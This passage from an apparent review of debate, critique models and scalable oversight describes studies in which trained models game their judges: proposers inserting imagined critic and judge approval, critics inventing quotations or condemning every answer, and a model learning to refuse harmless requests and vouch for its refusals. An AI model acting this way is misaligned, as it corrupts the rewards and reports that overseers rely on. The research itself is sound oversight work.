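Elasky and colleagues had first left mathematics out, because models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. The judge votes only on the final answer, so a critic that exposes a real error in the working can talk the judge out of a correct verdict. To find out whether the models were reciting memorised answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems from the preceding few months, and the same thing happened. Their June update nevertheless added three sets of olympiad problems, with these macro-F1 scores:

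| Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy for both the larger Qwen pairing and gpt-oss, and Elasky and colleagues count these among five successes in eight combinations of task and models. With gpt-oss, however, the judge scored 0.750 from the answer alone and 0.746 with debate. Consultancy had lowered the score by making the judge too ready to agree, and debate only avoided that loss. A developer could have had about the same score for less money by showing the judge no speeches.

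On mathematics, as on code, the pairing with the larger Qwen judge does better with the first critique than with the answer alone, and the other two do not. This is the comparison that the critic-judge gap should predict, since the gap is defined partly by how the judge does unaided. The result gives the rule some support, but these pairings had already helped to suggest the rule.

### Is this still debate?

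One of two objections a debate researcher raised in the comments on the post was that macro-F1 favours balanced verdicts and so might overstate debate's benefit. The evidence answers this objection. In their reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for the larger Qwen pairing on code, judges who accepted answers at random, but as often as the real judge did, would score 0.498 at debate's acceptance rate and 0.487 at consultancy's. This difference accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain. Youden's J also showed a significant advantage for debate in all five successes, and plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points on code and logic and by 2.5 and 5 points on mathematics.

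The other objection was that letting the critic agree turns the method into a "scaffolded grader", a judge with a helper, whereas scalable oversight research needs to study what happens between opponents. The researchers accepted the description. Under the training rewards they have in mind, the debaters compete when they disagree, gain nothing when they agree on a right answer, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one. They said they hoped to train models on both this game and the fully adversarial one.

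The objection limits what the audit can establish, because the audit assumes that the critic reports its verdicts honestly. A critic rewarded for winning might be just as good at recognising right answers but use that skill to attack them convincingly, and the audit would still rate it highly. The rule also does not apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides, such as those Carro and colleagues ran, because a debater who must disagree gives no verdict of its own to score.

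Even for cooperative critics, the rule is a hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues arrived at it by looking for a measure that separated three successes from two failures. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successes highest one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three pairings out of five, and a researcher who tries several measures has a fair chance of finding one that fits. The three successes also involved the most capable pairings, so general ability could partly explain the results. And because each critic came from the same family as its judge, nobody knows whether the gap predicts as well when the two have different blind spots. Changing the judge while keeping the debates fixed makes coincidence less likely, but only for one pairing on one task. In a proper test, researchers would measure the gap in new pairings of critics and judges from different families,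 and announce which pairings should gain before running the debates.

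## Critique models that point out flaws

The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested declared each answer right or wrong, so a judge could do better just by adopting the critic's verdict. Most critique models instead tell the judge what is wrong with an answer and where. This helps only if the critic can describe the flaw and the judge can confirm it.

### Finding more flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran an early test of critique models at OpenAI. Their model summarised one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They also trained it to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

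Paid labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw. With the critiques, labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without critiques.

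To check whether labellers were simply accepting false critiques, the people who had planted the flaws read what the labellers wrote. Labellers with critiques had found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers without them. The share of valid objections was nearly the same, at 71% with critiques and 73% without. The critiques helped, but labellers who had them still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

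Finding more flaws did not clearly lead to better judgments. In another experiment, labellers compared answers, and Saunders and colleagues treated the combined opinion of five people as correct. Critiques written by people made individual labellers more accurate, but the gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. There may have been little room for improvement, since these summaries were not very hard for people to judge.

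### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether their model could explain every flaw that it could detect. They compared three abilities, using pairs of answers that the model had written to the same question:

- **Producing.** The score is the average quality of the answers.
- **Detecting.** The model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the score is the quality of the one it rates as safer.
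- **Explaining.** The model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how serious the flaw is, and the score is the quality of the answer with the milder one.

If the model could explain everything it detected, the last two scores should be about equal. On summaries, the detection score was higher, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Showing people eight critiques of each summary narrowed the gap but apparently did not close it.

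A model can detect a flaw from statistical signs that do not explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their model may have recognised the writing style of a labeller whose summaries were often poor. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance without being able to say how. A model might have learned that short functions like the median function often fail their tests, and could then give it a low score without finding the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

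A judge who learns only that the function is probably wrong has nothing to check. She can trust the score, which leaves the decision to the model, or ignore it and accept a faulty function. The problem gets worse in training. If a critic cannot explain why a poor answer is worse than a good one, the judge will reward both, and the trained model may learn to give answers that only look good.

The gap between detecting and explaining flaws depends on the task. Saunders and colleagues also used artificial tasks in which a program checked every critique. In addition problems, the critic had to name a wrong digit and give the right one. It did better at explaining flaws than at detecting them, probably because it could guess and the program would reject false objections. In logic problems, the critic had to name a condition that the proposed solution broke. These critiques were just as easy to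 check, but the critic did better at detecting flaws than at explaining them. A critic may therefore fail to identify a specific flaw even when the flaw would be easy to confirm.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found cases where critics could explain a bug that a detector missed. They trained models to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the best detector was most confidently wrong, their critics named the bug about 54% of the time. A detector's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a critic can explain. However, these cases were selected for the detector's failures, so they don't show which ability is stronger overall.

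### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues built their critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic on those ratings. Knowing about a specific bug made rating easier. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall but agreed much more on whether a critique had mentioned the bug.

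CriticGPT caught a flaw of the kind that suits this method. A function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so a folder with a similar name would also pass. The flaw is in one line, and a reviewer can confirm it by trying a path that begins with "/safedir2".

The human reviewers in the comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. The preference fell to 63% on natural bugs, which were bugs in ChatGPT's code that a person had already noticed. They were therefore easier for people to find and less severe on average. Neither set contains natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones a judge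 most needs help with.

In a third test, the researchers ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that one reviewer had rated flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged.

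The most direct test of whether critiques improve verdicts found no significant benefit. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a hard competition problem, without running either. The researchers sampled many programs to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt to critique each program. It could not spot the bugs, so it lacked the advantage over the judge that Elasky and colleagues' successful critic had on similar problems.

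### What an invented flaw costs

A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and invents more false ones. McAleese and colleagues used this to make the trade-off adjustable. For each piece of code, their system writes 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest total:

Total = predicted quality + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus selects critiques that are more thorough but also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

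Adding a person improved the trade-off between catching bugs and inventing them. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but seldom added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working alone. On natural bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, close to the 63% for CriticGPT alone. People therefore helped mainly by filtering out false claims, which is possible only when a claim is easier to check than to come up with.

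How much filtering is worth depends on what a false alarm costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its internal code changes. They want each comment to maximise:

Value = P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 27% chance of being right. A comment about style that saves only 6 minutes needs a 95% chance.

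OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. Trębacz and colleagues instead prioritize catching as many mistakes as possible in the automated checks they use to train coding models. But McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce consistent biases into training labels, which could harm the trained model even if the critics catch more bugs.

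Published error rates for deployed reviewers are hard to interpret. At OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, after AI agents have tried to verify each bug. The two figures could describe equally accurate reviewers, because an author may leave a correct but minor comment alone and an engineer may ignore a false finding without marking it.

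Neither figure counts missed bugs. OpenAI also tested its reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, but such a test cannot include issues that everybody missed. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, the share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the new tool. This is evidence of more reviewing, but only indirect evidence of fewer bugs.

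OpenAI's figures are also relevant to shared errors, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Developers acted on 46% of comments on code written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on human code. Trębacz and colleagues take this to mean that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. However, when they gave the reviewer less compute, its detection of known issues fell faster on model-written code. Both differences are consistent with shared errors, but they could also arise if the two kinds of code contain different kinds of bugs.

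### Training critics to judge and to advise

A critic can give good advice about wrong answers and still do harm by criticising right ones. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, studied this in mathematics, with a solver that answers a problem, reads a critique and then revises. They first rewarded the critic according to the solver's results, and the outcome depended on the exact reward:

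- When the critic earned a point for every correct final answer, it became too cautious. The solver spoiled fewer right answers but did not correct many more wrong ones.
- When the critic earned a full point for a corrected answer and only a fifth of a point for a right answer left right, it became too aggressive. The solver corrected more answers but went on spoiling right ones.

Under either reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong answers, and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The critic earns reward only for correct verdicts in the first stage, and also for successful revisions in the second.

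With a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts to 82.8%, compared with 69.3% for the best alternative. This much better detection brought only a small further gain in the solver's accuracy after revision, from 46.1% to 48.6%. With no critic, the solver's accuracy was 36.9%.

They also found that a critic trained only to imitate example critiques lowered the solver's accuracy from 50.0% to 46.5% on a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. When an answer key decided which answers were wrong, the same critic raised accuracy to 56.3%. Its advice was useful, but its mistakes about which answers needed advice lowered accuracy by nearly ten points. A judge who can dismiss false objections would recover some of that loss.

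### Handing one claim to an outside checker

Sometimes the judge cannot confirm a flaw but a tool can. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' *RLAC* (2026), one model writes a short biography and a critic picks out a single claim that is likely to be wrong. An automatic checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns the reward; otherwise the writer does. Both models learn from the result.

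The critic only chooses which facts to check and does not have to persuade anyone. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, this method needed about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for a method that checks every fact. After training, 88.9% of the stated facts were correct, compared with 86.7% for the method that checks every fact.

The method depends on the checker's results. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, a smaller model ended at 60.7% correct, slightly below the 61.9% it had started with. The critic also has to keep learning. In a version for code, the critic proposes a test that the program may fail. When the critic was kept fixed, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over a few rounds, because the writer had learned to avoid the errors the critic usually looked for.

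### Weak critics of a stronger model

A critic may not need to be stronger than the model it criticises if the critique only has to prompt a better answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticised the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which the larger model then revised. The questions came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and GPQA, a set of science questions. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one of 16 attempts was right.

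| Critiques given to the stronger model | Instructions (IFEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| One harmful critique, reused for every attempt | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| A fresh critique for each attempt | 90.8% | 90.4% |

For harmful critiques, Jin and colleagues used ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find them. On IFEval, even these produced most of the gain, which suggests that making a second attempt mattered more than the critique's content. They did not test revision without a critique, which would have settled the question. On GPQA the content clearly mattered, since harmful critiques removed the whole benefit.

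They then trained the stronger model to answer as it would if it had seen a critique. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. In a similar experiment with smaller models on 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the last round. The training used only critiques that had led to a correct revised answer, so it required an answer key as well as the weak critic's hints.

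### Omissions and flaws without a location

Most of the critiques from Saunders and colleagues' model were about something the summary had left out. A judge can confirm an omission if the critic names the missing item and the passage contains it, as with the story set in a video game. It is harder to settle whether the item belonged in the summary. Every summary leaves things out, so a critic can always name one more. Minor flaws made up the largest part of the extra criticism in that experiment, and the researchers describe some of it as nit-picking.

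A checker that can test only what an answer states will miss omissions altogether, and training can exploit that. Wu and colleagues' biographies are an example, here with a 4-billion-parameter writer:

| Critic used in training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained along with the writer | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

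The fixed critic appears to do slightly better, but its writer achieved this by stating fewer facts, and it gave readers fewer correct ones than before training. No critic in this set-up could flag these omissions, because the checker could not test for missing facts.

In code, a test can expose an omission, as the list 1, 2, 3, 4 does for the median function. This works because the specification defines what the program should return. If the judge has no specification, source text or other statement of what an answer should contain, the only evidence that something is missing is the critic's opinion.

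Flaws that arise from how several parts of a program interact may be harder for critique models to point out. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, which suits a flaw in one place, and McAleese and colleagues tested it mostly on short pieces of code. They did not study bugs spread over many lines, which they expected to be harder to locate and explain. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer model shown only the changed lines often missed how a change affected the rest of the program. When they let it read the whole code base and run programs, it caught more of the critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Running the program may also help the human judge, who can see that it fails without first understanding why.

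## Debate used as a training signal

The critics described so far mostly helped a judge evaluate a fixed set of answers. When the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, the answers change in response, so a judge that did well on the first batch may do badly on later ones.

Reinforcement learning samples several answers to a question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If a judge accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, then on average:

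Extra reward for a right answer = T − F

This is Youden's J again, and training can push it towards zero in two ways. If the model finds a kind of wrong answer that the judge nearly always accepts, T and F both approach 1. If a critic learns to persuade the judge to reject every answer, both approach 0. Either way, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, and the model stops learning to be right. A test on a fixed set of answers measures T and F before training has had either effect.

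*More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports a clear case of the first failure, on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. A small Qwen3 model answered the problems, judged its own answers without an answer key and trained on the verdicts. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so only 21% of its answers were right. In one run, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, and T − F fell from 0.31 to 0.06. Averaged over three runs, the judge passed 94% of answers after training, when only 20% were right. The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so the gap must be small when a model is usually right. When a Qwen3 model was allowed to reason and started at 84% accuracy, the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training.

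A judge's score on a fixed test can also rank judges wrongly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tuned small judges to imitate a larger "gold-standard" judge, then trained models on the small judges' scores. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the gold-standard judge gave low marks to models trained with the non-reasoning judge and high marks to models trained with the reasoning one. Even the high marks were misleading, because one of these models had learned to refuse harmless requests and then vouch for its own refusals, which fooled the gold-standard judge too.

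Training against an imperfect judge does not always end this way. One experiment suggested that RLHF teaches models to mislead people about QuALITY stories. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, bug fixes and a newer model reversed that result, and training appeared to make answers much more accurate.

### Training a proposer against a critic

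Earlier experiments that trained debaters, such as the one by Arnesen and colleagues, assigned them sides and measured the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether debate makes the trained model itself more accurate. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which they never updated. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and they held back half for validation. The judge model could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

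Each debate had four steps:

1. The policy, acting as proposer, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as critic and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and gives eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer earns r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − r.

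If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The policy learns from both roles, but Kenton and colleagues would keep only the proposer's first answer in deployment. They are not very concerned if the critic sometimes lies, because its purpose is to improve the training signal.

For comparison, they trained the same policy on the judge's verdicts with no critic and, in a separate run, on the answer key, which gives an approximate upper limit on performance. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure results.

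| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

PGR = (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45

Debate therefore recovered 45% of a gap that was only 4.7 points wide. If debate's peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 73.69%, and the baseline and ceiling stayed the same, the share recovered would fall to 23%. The ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one problem as independent.

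### Verdicts that held up

The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy then fell even as the reward kept rising, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (MCC) declined steadily. With a critic, MCC held up for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its highest point. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot know when to stop training. Training too long would reduce accuracy a lot without a critic, but only a little with one.

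By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions written without a critic contained passages written as if by the judge or the opponent, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Any subset of letters 1 to 7 may remain, and the policy assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 next, so it answered 2⁷, or 128. But letter 9 may arrive at any later point, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. If k of the earlier letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities, and adding these up over all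 subsets gives the correct answer, 704. The policy surrounded its mistake with imagined approval from the critic and the judge, and the real judge accepted the answer.

A critic could stop this kind of error when it found a decisive fault. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It treated the numbers as the roots of a cubic equation and checked that the cubic's derivative had real roots, which doesn't guarantee that the cubic itself has three real roots. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that the cubic has only one real root at the proposed minimum, so no such three numbers exist. The judge rejected the answer.

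Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why debate kept the verdicts stable. It apparently mattered that the critic kept learning, because preliminary debates with a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic. The critic's instructions mattered much less. After training, it behaved the same way and rarely conceded, whether it was prompted to confirm correct solutions or to attack. When the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy reached a similar peak. They call this a mild test, and a prompt is presumably easier to override than a goal acquired in earlier training.

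The decay was also faster with fewer training problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training data, reward on the training problems rose faster and accuracy on new ones was worse. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a model could learn a trick on a few exploitable problems and use it on all the others.

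### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To see how judge strength affects the result, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by the proposer's rebuttal.

The weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest with no critic and slowest with a rebuttal. Validation accuracy was lowest with no critic and highest with a rebuttal, where it came close to the level reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal didn't help the ordinary judge, because one critique already kept its verdicts stable. Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals changed little in labelling without training.

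The transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. In its rebuttal, the proposer wrote in capital letters and made accusations against the critic. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when both sides were present. The extra turn seems to have helped by countering the critic's bluster with the proposer's, whereas the original hope was that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

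### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a limit, the critic's messages grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem. The judge favoured long critiques regardless of merit. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed, as expected when T and F both approach 0. They also note that the critic has a built-in advantage, since it can adapt its attack to a solution it has seen, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack.

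The researchers restored the balance by telling the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but accuracy remained stable. The researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

A word limit also restricts honest critics. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a judge who never hears the explanation may reward the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues did not need a word limit because, with their outside checker, critics gained nothing from false objections.

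Other ways of making the judge's job easier did worse than the baseline without a critic. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, perhaps because the policy had to follow the format as well as solve the problem.

### Accuracy that rose while critics misled the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. That experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as both proposer and critic, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the weaker judge. The trained model's accuracy rose, and with this judge it ended between the accuracy from training with no critic and that from training on the answer key. But the judge's verdicts got worse, because the critic learned to condemn nearly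 every solution in harsh, emotive language and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic at first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The two findings are compatible because the policy's accuracy depends on T − F, not on how many answers the judge accepts. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right answers (T) and 50% of wrong ones (F), and a hostile critic reduces these to 40% and 10%. The judge's accuracy on an 80%-correct set falls from 82% to 50%. But the average reward is still 0.3 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.4 before, so the policy can still learn. A critic that misleads the judge does the most damage when it succeeds so often that this difference disappears.

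Kenton and colleagues think saturation explains part of the difference between the experiments. The Qwen3 model had largely mastered MATH before training, and the judge could already recognise most right answers. To make room for improvement, the experimenters capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens, so some of the later rise in accuracy may come from the model learning to use its existing ability within that limit. When they used a judge as capable as the model being trained, its verdicts were nearly perfect at the start, and the different forms of training gave similar accuracy.

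Saturation is a less convincing explanation for the bad critiques. The critic on MATH had the last word in the longer game and could write up to 768 tokens a message, several times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed. Their critic dominated on a harder dataset when its critiques had no length limit. The rules of the game may therefore matter more than the difficulty of the problems. The main comparison on MATH used a single run of each method, so the size of its effects is uncertain.

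### Selecting answers in place of training

Training runs are expensive, so researchers at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety group, tested a substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model scored every exchange with its estimate of the probability that the solution was right. The researchers then calculated each solution's chance of being selected if the proposer drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest score. The highest-scoring solution has a 2% chance of selection with n = 1 and a 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or 18%, chance with n = 10. They could apply the same selection to the critic, which keeps the critique that lowers the score most.

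The main tests used 28 questions on programming (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs in Lean, all of which Sonnet answered correctly in between 5% and 60% of attempts. Without a critic, selecting the answers the judge scored highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on programming, even as the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic reduced this problem on programming and proofs. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where giving the proposer more room to reason worked better than debate.

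Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing to the benefit of having ordinary ones. This may not contradict Kenton and colleagues' finding that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, because best-of-n selection treats each question separately, so the proposer cannot learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to evade its criticism, as happened with the fixed critic Wu and colleagues used on code. The Arcadia researchers acknowledge that their method misses such effects, and they say their data cannot settle whether a stronger critic helps.

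One of their examples also shows that a persuasive critique can reach the right verdict with bad arithmetic. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. In the simplest disputed case, a walker starts at a hub with two neighbours. It reaches one neighbour on the first move and needs four more moves on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6, found no fault, and left the judge slightly in favour of the program. The winning critique claimed that the answer was 4 and reduced the judge's confidence in the program to zero. It was right to reject the formula, but a judge that checked the calculation would have found that 4 was wrong too.

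### What separates the three results

| | Gemini, competition problems | Qwen3, MATH | Sonnet 4.6, code, puzzles and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n selection |
| Room to improve | From below 67% to about 77% | Little, until a cap on reasoning created some | Chosen for low success rates |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens a message | One to three paragraphs |
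| Accuracy | Higher peak and no later collapse | Rose | Mostly rose with a critic |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed stable for longer | Rejected more right answers | Less misled on code and proofs |

Judge strength is the best-supported explanation, because Kenton and colleagues varied it while keeping the policy and the problems the same. A weaker judge was easier to exploit and had more to gain from debate. On MATH, the judge was already nearly perfect, so a critic could add little. As with untrained debaters, debate probably helps when the judge's strength is between these extremes.

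A critic may be more accurate than the judge and still fail to improve the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic on the answer key to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it became reasonably accurate. They rewarded another when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or that the judge changed them too rarely. The critic-judge gap measures how much the critic could help, but the judge may realize only part of that benefit during training.

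Room to improve also matters. When the policy has already mastered a task, there are few wrong answers to catch, so neither exploitation nor preventing it has much effect on accuracy. But no one has varied room to improve on its own. The experiments on competition problems and MATH also differed in their models, critique lengths and turn order.

Scoring only the final answer makes a critic's job harder in mathematics than in programming. One failing input shows that a program is wrong, but a judge who accepts that a mathematical step is false may still have to solve the problem, as with the olympiad problems in the labelling experiments. Kenton and colleagues list this among their limitations because it removes some of the advantage debate is meant to gain by narrowing a dispute to one step. This limitation cannot explain every difference, because one faulty step also invalidates a Lean proof,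 yet rebuttals made results worse there.

The debaters also need enough ability to learn the game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two one-billion-parameter models on QuALITY. One broke a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimated how likely each was to be true. The rules came from a theoretical design in which honest play should win, but the models settled into uninformative strategies. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can reach, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. The experiment used only very small models, so it is hard to tell whether they are right about scale.

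## Debate and consultancy with human judges

Language models judged most of the debates on closed questions and all of those used for training. Human judges often begin with a belief about the answer or about how much to trust the system. Several experiments have tested whether help from a model still improves their verdicts.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues let participants consult a 52-billion-parameter chat model while answering questions from MMLU and QuALITY. For QuALITY, participants could view the story for only five minutes per question.

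| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People who consulted the model did better than the model alone or people without it. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

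Only four people worked on each task. The researchers had dropped a fifth participant from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model's own accuracy. This was reasonable for a design that needed the model to be stronger than the participants, but it removed the people least likely to benefit. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not. They may have learned which tactics worked, although their accuracy barely rose between the first and second halves. Even among votes with the highest possible confidence, 19% were wrong on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY.

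### When the model is right three times in four

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They suspect that people answer if they know and otherwise accept what the model tells them. That would let a person and a model together outscore either one alone without anybody detecting the model's mistakes. Hard questions may also take longer, so the pattern doesn't prove that people use this strategy. If they do, the advantage of working together will shrink as models come to know everything their users know.

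Their first experiment used questions on subjects that people would know little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four questions right. Participants knew that it was usually right. They could question it freely but could not search the web. Half first read a model-written argument for each answer.

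People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but the model alone scored 75%. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit from the arguments. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments helped on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

A short calculation shows why it is hard to add anything to a fairly accurate model. Let p be the share of questions the model gets right, R the share of its right answers that the person rejects, and W the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. With two options, the person's accuracy is:

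p(1 − R) + (1 − p)W

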